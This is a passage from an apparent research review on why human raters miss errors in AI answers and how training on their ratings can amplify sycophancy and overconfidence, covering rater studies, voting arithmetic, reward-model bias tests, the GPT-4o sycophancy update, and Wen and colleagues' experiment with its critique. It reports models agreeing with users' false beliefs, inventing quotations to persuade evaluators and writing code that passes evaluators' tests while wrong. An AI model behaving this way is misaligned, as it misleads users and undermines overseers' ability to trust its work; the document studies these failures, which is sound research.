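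Highly qualified judges can miss errors under time pressure too. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people graded more than 5,000 AI-written proofs in four weeks, an average of over 400 gradings each. All had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They could decline proofs that were too complex or outside their expertise, and they could usually see an AI-written list of possible problems. When two judges disagreed about a proof, it was usually because one had overlooked an error.

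None of these studies gave similar raters different amounts of time to judge the same answers. They therefore show roughly how long careful checking takes, but not how many more errors people would catch with each extra minute.

### What raters are asked and paid to do

Raters who have the time and knowledge to check an answer may still not do so if they think their job is to choose the answer they like. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should try to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But the researchers didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, although they could have discovered this by clicking.

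Bai and colleagues chose raters by how well they wrote and how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, not by how accurately they judged answers. The theory was that such people would also be better judges. When the researchers later compared verdicts on about 320 pairs of answers, the crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

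Pay may affect how carefully people work. About 80% of Bai and colleagues' data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers typically get a fixed amount per task and so earn more by finishing quickly. The researchers found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. They said honesty wasn't their main focus, because they thought other methods might teach it more effectively than human feedback alone.

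Ouyang and colleagues selected InstructGPT's raters more formally. They tested whether candidates could recognize sensitive content, whether they ranked answers as the researchers did, and how well they wrote replies to sensitive prompts. They also asked candidates to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech. None of these criteria directly tested whether candidates could find factual errors.

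Even in the final evaluations, when raters were supposed to put truthfulness first, their instructions told them to prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. A rater could therefore notice a small error and still follow the instructions by choosing the answer that contained it. If a reward model were trained on that choice, its training data wouldn't show that the rater had noticed the error.

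Developers can instead make checking part of the task. The programmers who caught 98% of flawed programs for Recchia and colleagues had to supply four test cases that a program passed if they judged it correct, or one that it failed if they judged it wrong. Kabir and colleagues' programmers, who had no such requirement and only about four minutes per pair of answers, missed 39% of wrong answers. The programs and participants also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the test cases. But writing a test case at least makes it hard to approve a program without thinking about what it does.

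Warning raters about errors may help some of them. Partway through the medical work, Recchia and colleagues began telling the clinicians that the model got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician, who answered every question, agreed with the model on 69% of questions before the warning and 58% afterwards, while their agreement with the official key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, who shared the second set of reviews, showed no significant change. The later questions may have differed from the earlier ones, so the warning might not have caused the improvement.

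Paying people for correct answers doesn't reliably help either, as Speckmann and Unkelbach showed in experiments using questions with false premises. The non-experts in GPQA worked hard for their bonuses, but their effort didn't make up for their lack of knowledge.

### When a majority vote helps

Developers can also ask several people to judge the same answer and take the majority verdict. Suppose that each of five raters has a 65% chance of being right. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right. There are ten possible groups of three, five possible groups of four and one group of five, so the probability is:

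10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

The majority is therefore right 76% of the time, compared with 65% for one rater. But if the answer contains a persuasive error that each rater has only a 30% chance of catching, the same formula gives the majority a 16% chance of catching it, about half the chance of one rater.

| Number of raters | Majority right, if each is right 65% of the time | Majority catches the error, if each catches it 30% of the time |
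| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 30% |
| 3 | 72% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 16% |
| 15 | 89% | 5% |

A majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is more common, so it improves on individual raters when they are right more than half of the time and makes the result worse when they are wrong more than half. The second case is plausible, since Wen and colleagues found that people caught roughly 30% of a model's wrong answers on a reading test after it had gone through RLHF.

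Both columns assume that raters err independently and that every answer is equally difficult. Real answers vary in difficulty, and averages can hide this. If raters are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the answers and 20% of the time on the rest, their average is still 65%, but a majority of five is right only 72% of the time. Using a majority raises accuracy from 80% to 94% on the easier answers but lowers it from 20% to 6% on the harder ones. Adding more raters can't raise overall accuracy above 75%, because the majority gets almost all of the harder answers wrong.

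A developer could catch more errors by rejecting an answer whenever any rater objects. If each of five independent raters has a 30% chance of catching an error, at least one of them will catch it 83% of the time. But if each rater also objects to 20% of right answers, at least one of the five will object to 67% of right answers. This rule could be useful for deciding which answers to send to a specialist, but using it as a final verdict would reject most of the right answers.

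Keeping every rater's verdict is often better than combining the verdicts into a single vote. In the same example, an average of 30% of raters object to a wrong answer and 20% object to a right one. A majority vote would usually approve both, but with enough raters a developer could see that the wrong answer gets more objections. A reward model trained on all the individual verdicts could also learn from this difference. But it would learn nothing useful from an error that raters are no more likely to object to than a correct statement.

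### When raters share a mistake

Extra raters help least when a false belief is widespread. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions, such as that all cells have a nucleus or that it is dangerous to wake a sleepwalker. For each misconception, they showed five crowdworkers two replies to someone who believed it, one that agreed convincingly and one that explained why the belief was wrong.

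The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by the probability that the model Claude 2 gave to each claim being true, which is a rough guide to what people believe. The crowdworkers couldn't use the internet or other fact-checking tools because the researchers wanted to see how well non-experts could tell the answers apart by themselves.

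Some crowdworkers may have already believed the misconception, and a persuasive answer may have convinced others. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers acknowledge that a few of the "misconceptions" may also be true. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to reduce the problem. This should work for misconceptions that most raters reject, but when most raters accept one, a majority vote would favor the false answer even more often than a single rater would.

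Experts can share mistakes too. Two clinicians answered each of the 319 medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, and each chose the official answer slightly more than half the time. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have missed the official answer on about 70 questions, but both missed it on 97. The agreement rates that Recchia and colleagues report imply that the two clinicians chose the same unofficial answer on about 79 of those 97 questions. On the other 222 questions, where at least one of them chose the official answer, they agreed only 52% of the time.

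The clinicians therefore agreed with each other most often when both were wrong according to the key. They had all read the model's answer, which may have led them to the same mistake. But the key could also have been wrong. The researchers looked for questions on which the model disagreed with the key, so they probably picked up more than the usual share of faulty keys. When two clinicians and the model reach the same conclusion, we can't tell from their agreement alone whether the model misled the clinicians or the exam question was bad.

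### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers often report high inter-rater agreement as a sign that their labels are reliable. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges grade about 10% of their proofs, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of these. To estimate how often one judge is wrong, they assumed that the judges' mistakes were independent. Two judges with an error rate of *p* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

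0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

This gives an error rate of 5%. As with the verdicts on paltering, judges who were usually wrong (here, 95% of the time) would agree equally often, but that is implausible for people with this much mathematical training.

A less extreme possibility is that some errors are so subtle that every judge misses them. If this were true of 10% of the proofs, the judges would agree on all of those, and the observed agreement of 90.4% would imply an overall error rate of about 15%, three times the original estimate. Dekoninck and colleagues' figure is therefore more like a lower limit than a measurement, unless the judges made their mistakes independently.

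The error rate also combines wrongly rejected proofs with missed errors. Judges marked about 57% of the proofs as wrong, and most disagreements came from overlooked errors. If all of them did, and the judges missed errors independently, each judge would have missed about 9% of the wrong proofs. That would still be much better than most human detection rates, but it is nearly twice the 5% figure.

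More training or stricter selection doesn't always produce more agreement among raters. Ouyang and colleagues' screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. This doesn't show that the second group was better at judging answers, because they might have relied more on obvious features such as length or formatting, which people can agree about without checking anything.

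Subject knowledge seemed to increase agreement in Florescu and colleagues' study. The two psychology students gave different verdicts on 24% of the 300 definitions. Two medical students disagreed on 14% of the 174 medical definitions, and two people trained in physics disagreed on only one of the 42 physics definitions. But the physics pair marked almost every definition as wrong, which left little room for disagreement. There was no answer key, so we can't tell whether they were right to reject so many.

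Two pairs of raters can reach quite different conclusions about the same answers. Florescu and colleagues repeated an earlier study in which a different pair of raters had judged the same 300 definitions from three AI systems. The table gives the share of definitions that both members of each pair marked as inaccurate.

| System | Original pair | New pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% |
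| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The original pair's verdicts suggest that the first system is much more accurate than the third, while the new pair's suggest little difference. Agreement within each pair was moderate, with an alpha of 0.59 for the original raters and 0.47 for the new ones. A developer who had hired only one pair would not have known that another pair might rank the systems differently.

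*QEDBENCH* brought in another expert when two raters disagreed, which can correct a mistake that only one of them made. If both raters miss the same error, they agree, and the third expert never sees the answer. To find shared mistakes, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, for example from running a program or planting errors in correct answers.

An official answer key can provide such evidence, but experts write those too. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, are invalid. Error rates can be much higher in harder subjects. More than 1,000 subject experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and $500,000 in prizes was offered to contributors. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that, after the exam's release, researchers at the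 organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong. A study that used those answers as gold labels would mark some raters wrong when they had spotted real errors.

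## What does a model learn from ratings that miss errors?

When a rater prefers a wrong answer because they missed the error, their rating slightly rewards the model for being wrong. One such rating hardly matters among tens of thousands. But if raters tend to make the same mistake, training can turn their slight preference for a wrong answer into a strong tendency in the model to give it.

### How a slight preference grows

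Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, one confident and wrong, the other hedged and right. Suppose also that raters notice the error a quarter of the time, and always choose the right answer when they do. When they miss the error, they choose the confident answer four times out of five. Overall, they prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6).

Developers usually turn choices like these into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other:

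P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Rearranging this gives the difference in reward:

reward of A − reward of B = ln(P / (1 − P)) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The developer then trains the language model to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result about the best solution to this problem. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling affects both answers equally, so the odds of the wrong answer against the right one change by a factor of:

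e^(0.405/λ) = 1.5^(1/λ)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that first gave the wrong answer 10% of the time would end up giving it 86% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other preferences.

| How often raters prefer the wrong answer | Odds of the wrong answer multiplied by | Wrong answers after training, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
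| 40% | 0.017 | 0.2% |
| 48% | 0.45 | 5% |
| 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 52% | 2.2 | 20% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 45% |
| 60% | 58 | 86% |

If raters instead prefer the right answer 60% of the time, training almost eliminates the wrong one. A heavier penalty weakens both effects. With a penalty weight of 1, a 60% preference for the wrong answer would raise its frequency only from 10% to 14%.

### What the calculation leaves out

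The calculation assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly and training that reaches the ideal solution. Real reward models learn from limited data and apply what they learn from one question to others. Real training also stops short of the ideal, so the increase in wrong answers could be much smaller. But the reward model may make its own mistakes, which training can also exploit.

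A real model also has more than two possible answers. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can agree in one way or correct the user in ten equally likely ways. Raters prefer agreement to each of nine clumsy corrections 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, a clear and tactful correction, to agreement 99% of the time. Raters still prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. But the average reward for correcting the user is slightly higher, because a 99% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6 points and a 60% preference to only 0.4. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones in this way.

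Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added hints that the user believed a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

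They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the kept answer more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less likely on the others. This supports the prediction that training follows the direction of the reward, but the experiment involved no human raters, so it doesn't show how much of the lean toward agreement came from errors that people had missed.

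### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters are especially likely to repeat the same mistake when some of the evidence is hidden from them. Lang and colleagues, who gave the example of an assistant that hides error messages, define two ways training can then go wrong, both by comparing the trained model with the best possible one.

- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate the trained model's results by more than they would overestimate the best model's, and the trained model's results look better to them.
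- **Overjustification:** raters underestimate the trained model's results by less than they would underestimate the best model's, but the trained model's results are actually worse.

Their main theorem is that if a model earns top ratings but isn't the best, it must show at least one of the two when compared with any best model that doesn't earn top ratings. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see.

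Another of their examples, simplified here and given made-up numbers, shows how each can arise. An assistant has to install a software package. It can install the package quietly, which leaves the log empty and is worth 3 points to the user. It can instead print a long log that proves the installation succeeded, but the user finds this tedious, so it is worth only 2. Doing nothing also leaves the log empty and is worth 0.

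A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 50% chance that the package is installed will value the result at 1.5. The rater values the long log at 2, so the assistant learns to print it, even though a quiet installation would have been worth 3. This is overjustification, which Lang and colleagues compare to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how much they did last week and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

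A more trusting rater, who thinks there is a 90% chance that the package is installed, values an empty log at 2.7. Doing nothing now looks as good as a quiet installation, because both leave the log empty. If installing sometimes produces a visible error, doing nothing looks better, so the assistant learns to do nothing. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater values the assistant's work at 2.7 when it is worth 0. The shopping chatbot did something similar when it recommended a vacuum cleaner without mentioning that the filter type was unknown.

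Making raters more suspicious therefore doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a suspicious rater can teach the assistant to waste effort proving that its work is good. Lang and colleagues tested their examples only with simulated raters, who chose sensibly given their beliefs. The researchers expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

### Agreeing with the user

Raters can also prefer a false answer because it supports what the user already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in about 15,000 of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. They then estimated how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred.

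Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. But the effects were modest, and no feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 (2023) on the 266 misconceptions they had shown to crowdworkers. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

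The crowdworkers usually chose the truth, but they compared the false answers only with the explained corrections. The 95% figure may therefore reflect a dislike of unhelpful replies more than a liking for flattery. The false answers were also unusually persuasive because the researchers used a similar reward model to choose each one from 4,096 attempts.

In a further test, researchers told a model to write deceptive answers and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers to each misconception. For about three-quarters of the hardest misconceptions, at least one answer was truthful despite the instructions. The reward model picked a truthful answer for only about a quarter of the hardest misconceptions.

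Training had mixed effects on sycophancy. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, it increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user liked the text. It also became more likely to repeat a user's mistake about who had written a poem. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often as the number of options grew. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

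### The GPT-4o update

User ratings probably made a deployed model worse in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, but it also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal.

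The earlier calculation suggests that a small change in the balance between user ratings and the main signal could greatly change how often a model gives wrong answers. Suppose user ratings give a flattering wrong answer 0.405 more reward than the right one, while the main signal gives the right answer 0.5 more. The right answer then gets about 0.1 more reward in total, and with a penalty weight of 0.1, training would reduce the share of wrong answers from 10% to about 4%. If the main signal had half the weight, training would raise the share to about 34%. These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

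OpenAI's tests before the launch had some of the same weaknesses as the training. The user trial measured ratings, preferences between answers and how people used the model, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. The company gave the users' favorable reactions more weight than its expert testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on a Friday. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday to reduce the sycophancy and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". The company has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior.

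All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The company didn't publish a comparison between versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### What reward models prefer

Reward models can also favor the confident tone that makes errors harder for people to notice. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added confidence scores from 0 to 10 to answers from a standard test of reward models. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, even when the test counted that answer as the worse of its pair.

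Language models also reported higher confidence after RLHF, but their confidence didn't always become less accurate. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Standard RLHF lowered this error in nine of 12 tests for one of their two main models, and slightly raised it in most of the tests for the other.

The improvements in calibration seem to have come from better answers, since the model remained just as sure of itself. When the first model reasoned through school maths problems, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while its calibration error fell from 44 to 26 percentage points. At those accuracies, a model that always claimed to be 100% sure would have had calibration errors of 45 and 26 points.

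Leng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the reward model to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. On a set of commonsense questions, this lowered one model's calibration error from 17 points to 12, and an alternative method lowered it to 5. But if raters preferred a wrong answer because they missed its error, the first method would train the reward model to favor stating that answer confidently.

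More recent reward models have similar biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model on a leading leaderboard. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

The sycophancy test used only questions that each reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. The test then added a user's suggested answer to each question and measured how often the reward model preferred that answer.

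| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

A perfect reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Even the best of the five abandoned a correct answer about a quarter of the time. The study didn't trace these biases to particular ratings. Human raters may not be responsible for all of them, because reward models can also learn from comparisons made by AI.

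Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against hedging by finding and removing a pattern in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging. This didn't noticeably reduce overall accuracy. The same approach didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems.

Correcting a bias can also create a new one. The older model preferred long answers. Developers of several newer models tried to remove that preference, but those models sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer (2026) prove that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to a different bias can look identical on the data used to check the correction. None of the 30 published works on such corrections that they reviewed reported enough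 evidence to show that its method had worked.

### How much of this comes from ratings?

Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. The models first learned from large amounts of text, then imitated example answers, and then trained on comparisons between answers. Three tests for each model gave nine before-and-after results for the comparison stage.

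By the end of the imitation stage, every sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its value after the later training on comparisons. That training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five.

This is good evidence that removing sycophancy from the ratings wouldn't be enough to remove it from the model, but it doesn't show that ratings are harmless. More powerful models, themselves trained on preferences, wrote many of the example answers, so Yang and colleagues can't rule out an indirect influence from ratings. If raters reliably preferred corrections, the comparison stage should also have reduced the existing sycophancy, but mostly it didn't reduce it by much.

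People may also be right to prefer an agreeable answer, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to rate how far answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and to assess whether the user's claims were valid. In a check on 299 answers, the judge matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time.

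| Preference data | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two collections. It won only 52% of the time in Community Alignment, whose creators recruited people from five countries to capture diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the preference for agreement as weak, but in the idealized calculation, a 59% win rate would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by more than 30.

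Raters' preference for the more agreeable answer was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a valid fact. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims on Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer still won more often than it lost, by 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points among Anthropic's crowdworkers, and in Community Alignment the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won.

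Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people who do this will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because the beliefs in the prompt are their own. The Chatbot Arena result fits that idea, but the collections being compared also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison isn't a direct test.

### Has human feedback made models more truthful?

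Training a model on ratings from people who miss many errors can still make it more truthful overall. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

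Some of that improvement came from an earlier stage of training, in which InstructGPT learned to imitate answers that contractors wrote. A version that stopped after this stage made up information less often than the version trained further on ratings.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) also reported gains, using a version of GPT-3 that could search the web and quote its sources. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the best model's answers were truthful and 54% were both truthful and informative, well above GPT-3's results. Raters could check the model's claims against the quotations. But searching the web would probably have helped the model even without human feedback.

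*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) found the opposite effect, with truthfulness falling by 25% on average when small open models were trained on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The models, raters and training methods all differed from OpenAI's, so it isn't clear what caused the different results. Together, the three studies suggest that human feedback can improve truthfulness but doesn't reliably do so.

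### When missed errors don't matter much

A low detection rate doesn't necessarily make a model less truthful. In the example at the start of this section, raters caught a quarter of errors, and when they missed one, they chose the confident, wrong answer 80% of the time. If they had chosen at random when they missed an error, they would have preferred the wrong answer 37.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.5), and in the idealized calculation, training would have reduced wrong answers from 10% to less than 0.1%.

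What a model learns depends on how often raters catch errors and which answer they prefer when they miss one. Wen and colleagues found that raters caught about 30% of errors on their reading test after RLHF. At a 30% catch rate, raters will still favor the correct answer overall if they choose the wrong one less than 71% of the time when they miss the error. An assertive tone can make errors harder to notice and make the wrong answer more appealing to raters who miss them.

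Random rating errors are less of a problem than a consistent preference for the wrong answer. If raters prefer the wrong answer 37.5% of the time, replacing a fifth of their ratings with coin flips raises that to 40%. Training still favors the right answer, just less strongly. Chance could mislead a developer who collected only ten comparisons, since the wrong answer would win a majority about 17% of the time. With 100 comparisons, that falls to about 2%, but more data won't help if raters prefer the wrong answer more than half the time.

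Missed errors also matter less when the model almost never makes them. If a model gives a particular wrong answer once in a million attempts, multiplying the odds of that answer by 58 still leaves it at about one in 17,000. Other reward signals, such as tests that check whether a program works, can help if they have enough weight in the total reward to override the ratings.

But even if raters miss very few errors, a reward model may learn to reward confidence itself. This can happen when most of the confident answers in its training data are correct, because raters will rightly prefer them. The language model could then become more confident on questions where it is usually wrong, including questions that no rater saw. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise a similar concern that rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right may also teach it to agree with users who are wrong.

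## Has training on human feedback been shown to make errors harder for people to see?

In theory, training on human feedback can teach a model to make the kinds of errors that raters miss. To test this, researchers have to show people wrong answers from before and after training and compare how many they accept. Wen and colleagues did this for a paper at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, and found that people accepted many more wrong answers after the training. Critics later examined the code and found that the model had rarely received enough information to answer the experiment's reading questions correctly. The experiment still shows that people missed many errors, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary human feedback was the cause.

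### The experiment

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, a different model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult puzzle. Both were small models, with about 7 billion parameters, that had started by imitating examples. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, using three rewards:

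- for reading, a task-specific reward model that predicted how people would judge arguments about such passages;
- also for reading, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena;
- for programming, a reward for passing the two easiest tests that came with each puzzle.

The programming reward stood in for human ratings, which were too few to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing simple tests. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as the verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

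Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten computer science and electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

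These evaluators were probably more careful than typical raters. The researchers hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who simply agreed with the model. They paid $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

Evaluators rated their confidence that an answer was correct from 0% to 100%, in steps of 25. The researchers counted an answer as accepted only if the rating was above 50%, so 50% ("unsure") counted as not accepting it. But the pay for the programming task discouraged people from choosing "unsure". That choice earned $2, the same as being wrong with 75% confidence, so evaluators lost nothing by guessing.

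### More wrong answers accepted

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Incorrect verdicts before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' correctness barely changed, but approval of their answers rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward and 14.3 for programming. After the task-specific training, evaluators did worse than chance, although this measure counts being unsure about a right answer as a mistake.

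The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increases can't be due to the trained model failing on different questions. But each comparison included only about 100 such questions. If each answer got one verdict, the margin of error on each increase would be roughly 13 points either way. The two "before" figures for reading differ by almost 6 points, even though they come from the same starting model.

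Most evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained (71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% for programming), so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the results. Evaluators also put in at least as much effort after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

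### How the wrong answers got through

Wen and colleagues looked at evaluators' explanations to see what had convinced them. The model invented evidence for its answers both before and after training, but the inventions became more persuasive. Before training, some were irrelevant or made no sense. One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model defended the wrong answer with a made-up quotation, in which named researchers estimated that open access would add $16 billion a year to the US economy. One evaluator responded, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

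Most people couldn't have read a whole passage in three minutes to look for the quotation, because the passages averaged more than 3,500 words (about 5,000 tokens). Other arguments quoted real sentences selectively, so finding the quotation wouldn't have exposed the error.

The trained model also contradicted itself less. The starting model sometimes argued for one option and then the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, it tended to defend one answer throughout, and the flaws in its reasoning were subtler.

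Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The starting model's program passed 58% of the full set but often failed immediately when the evaluator tested it.

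The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on testing. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The researchers confirmed that the wrong programs had become more complex and less clearly divided into parts, but didn't count how often each of the other tactics occurred.

Wen and colleagues also tried a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect wrong programs. It did little better than chance on this model, though it had worked almost perfectly on one that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

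### Rewarding correct answers instead

If imperfect rewards caused the problem, rewarding only correct answers should reduce it. Wen and colleagues tested this on 160 of the 250 questions for each task. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. Evaluators judging the programs also became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better.

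The improvement on reading may be partly due to how the evaluations were scored. The model learned to choose the right option but not to explain it well, and its unconvincing explanations led many evaluators to say they were unsure. That lowered the false positive rate even if people were no better at recognizing errors.

This comparison suggests that the original rewards were at fault, but it can't show which of their flaws mattered. The critics found a serious flaw in those rewards that most human raters wouldn't share.

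### What the training left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first reran the reading experiment with the general reward. They reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even the original starting model chose B 88.5% of the time.

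Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that the reward models had never received the stories that the questions were about, so they could score how good an argument sounded but couldn't check it against the story. During reinforcement learning, the language model received only about the first 480 tokens of each story, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it classified about 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question.

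A model in this position can't learn to answer most of the questions correctly, but it can still earn more reward by writing more convincing arguments, including by inventing evidence.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper never mentions these limits. A table in the paper's appendix does list the reward model's inputs, without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so readers could easily have assumed the table was abbreviated.

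The programming experiment had milder problems. The code cut off 30–35% of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the increase in accepted errors.

### Repairing the reading experiment

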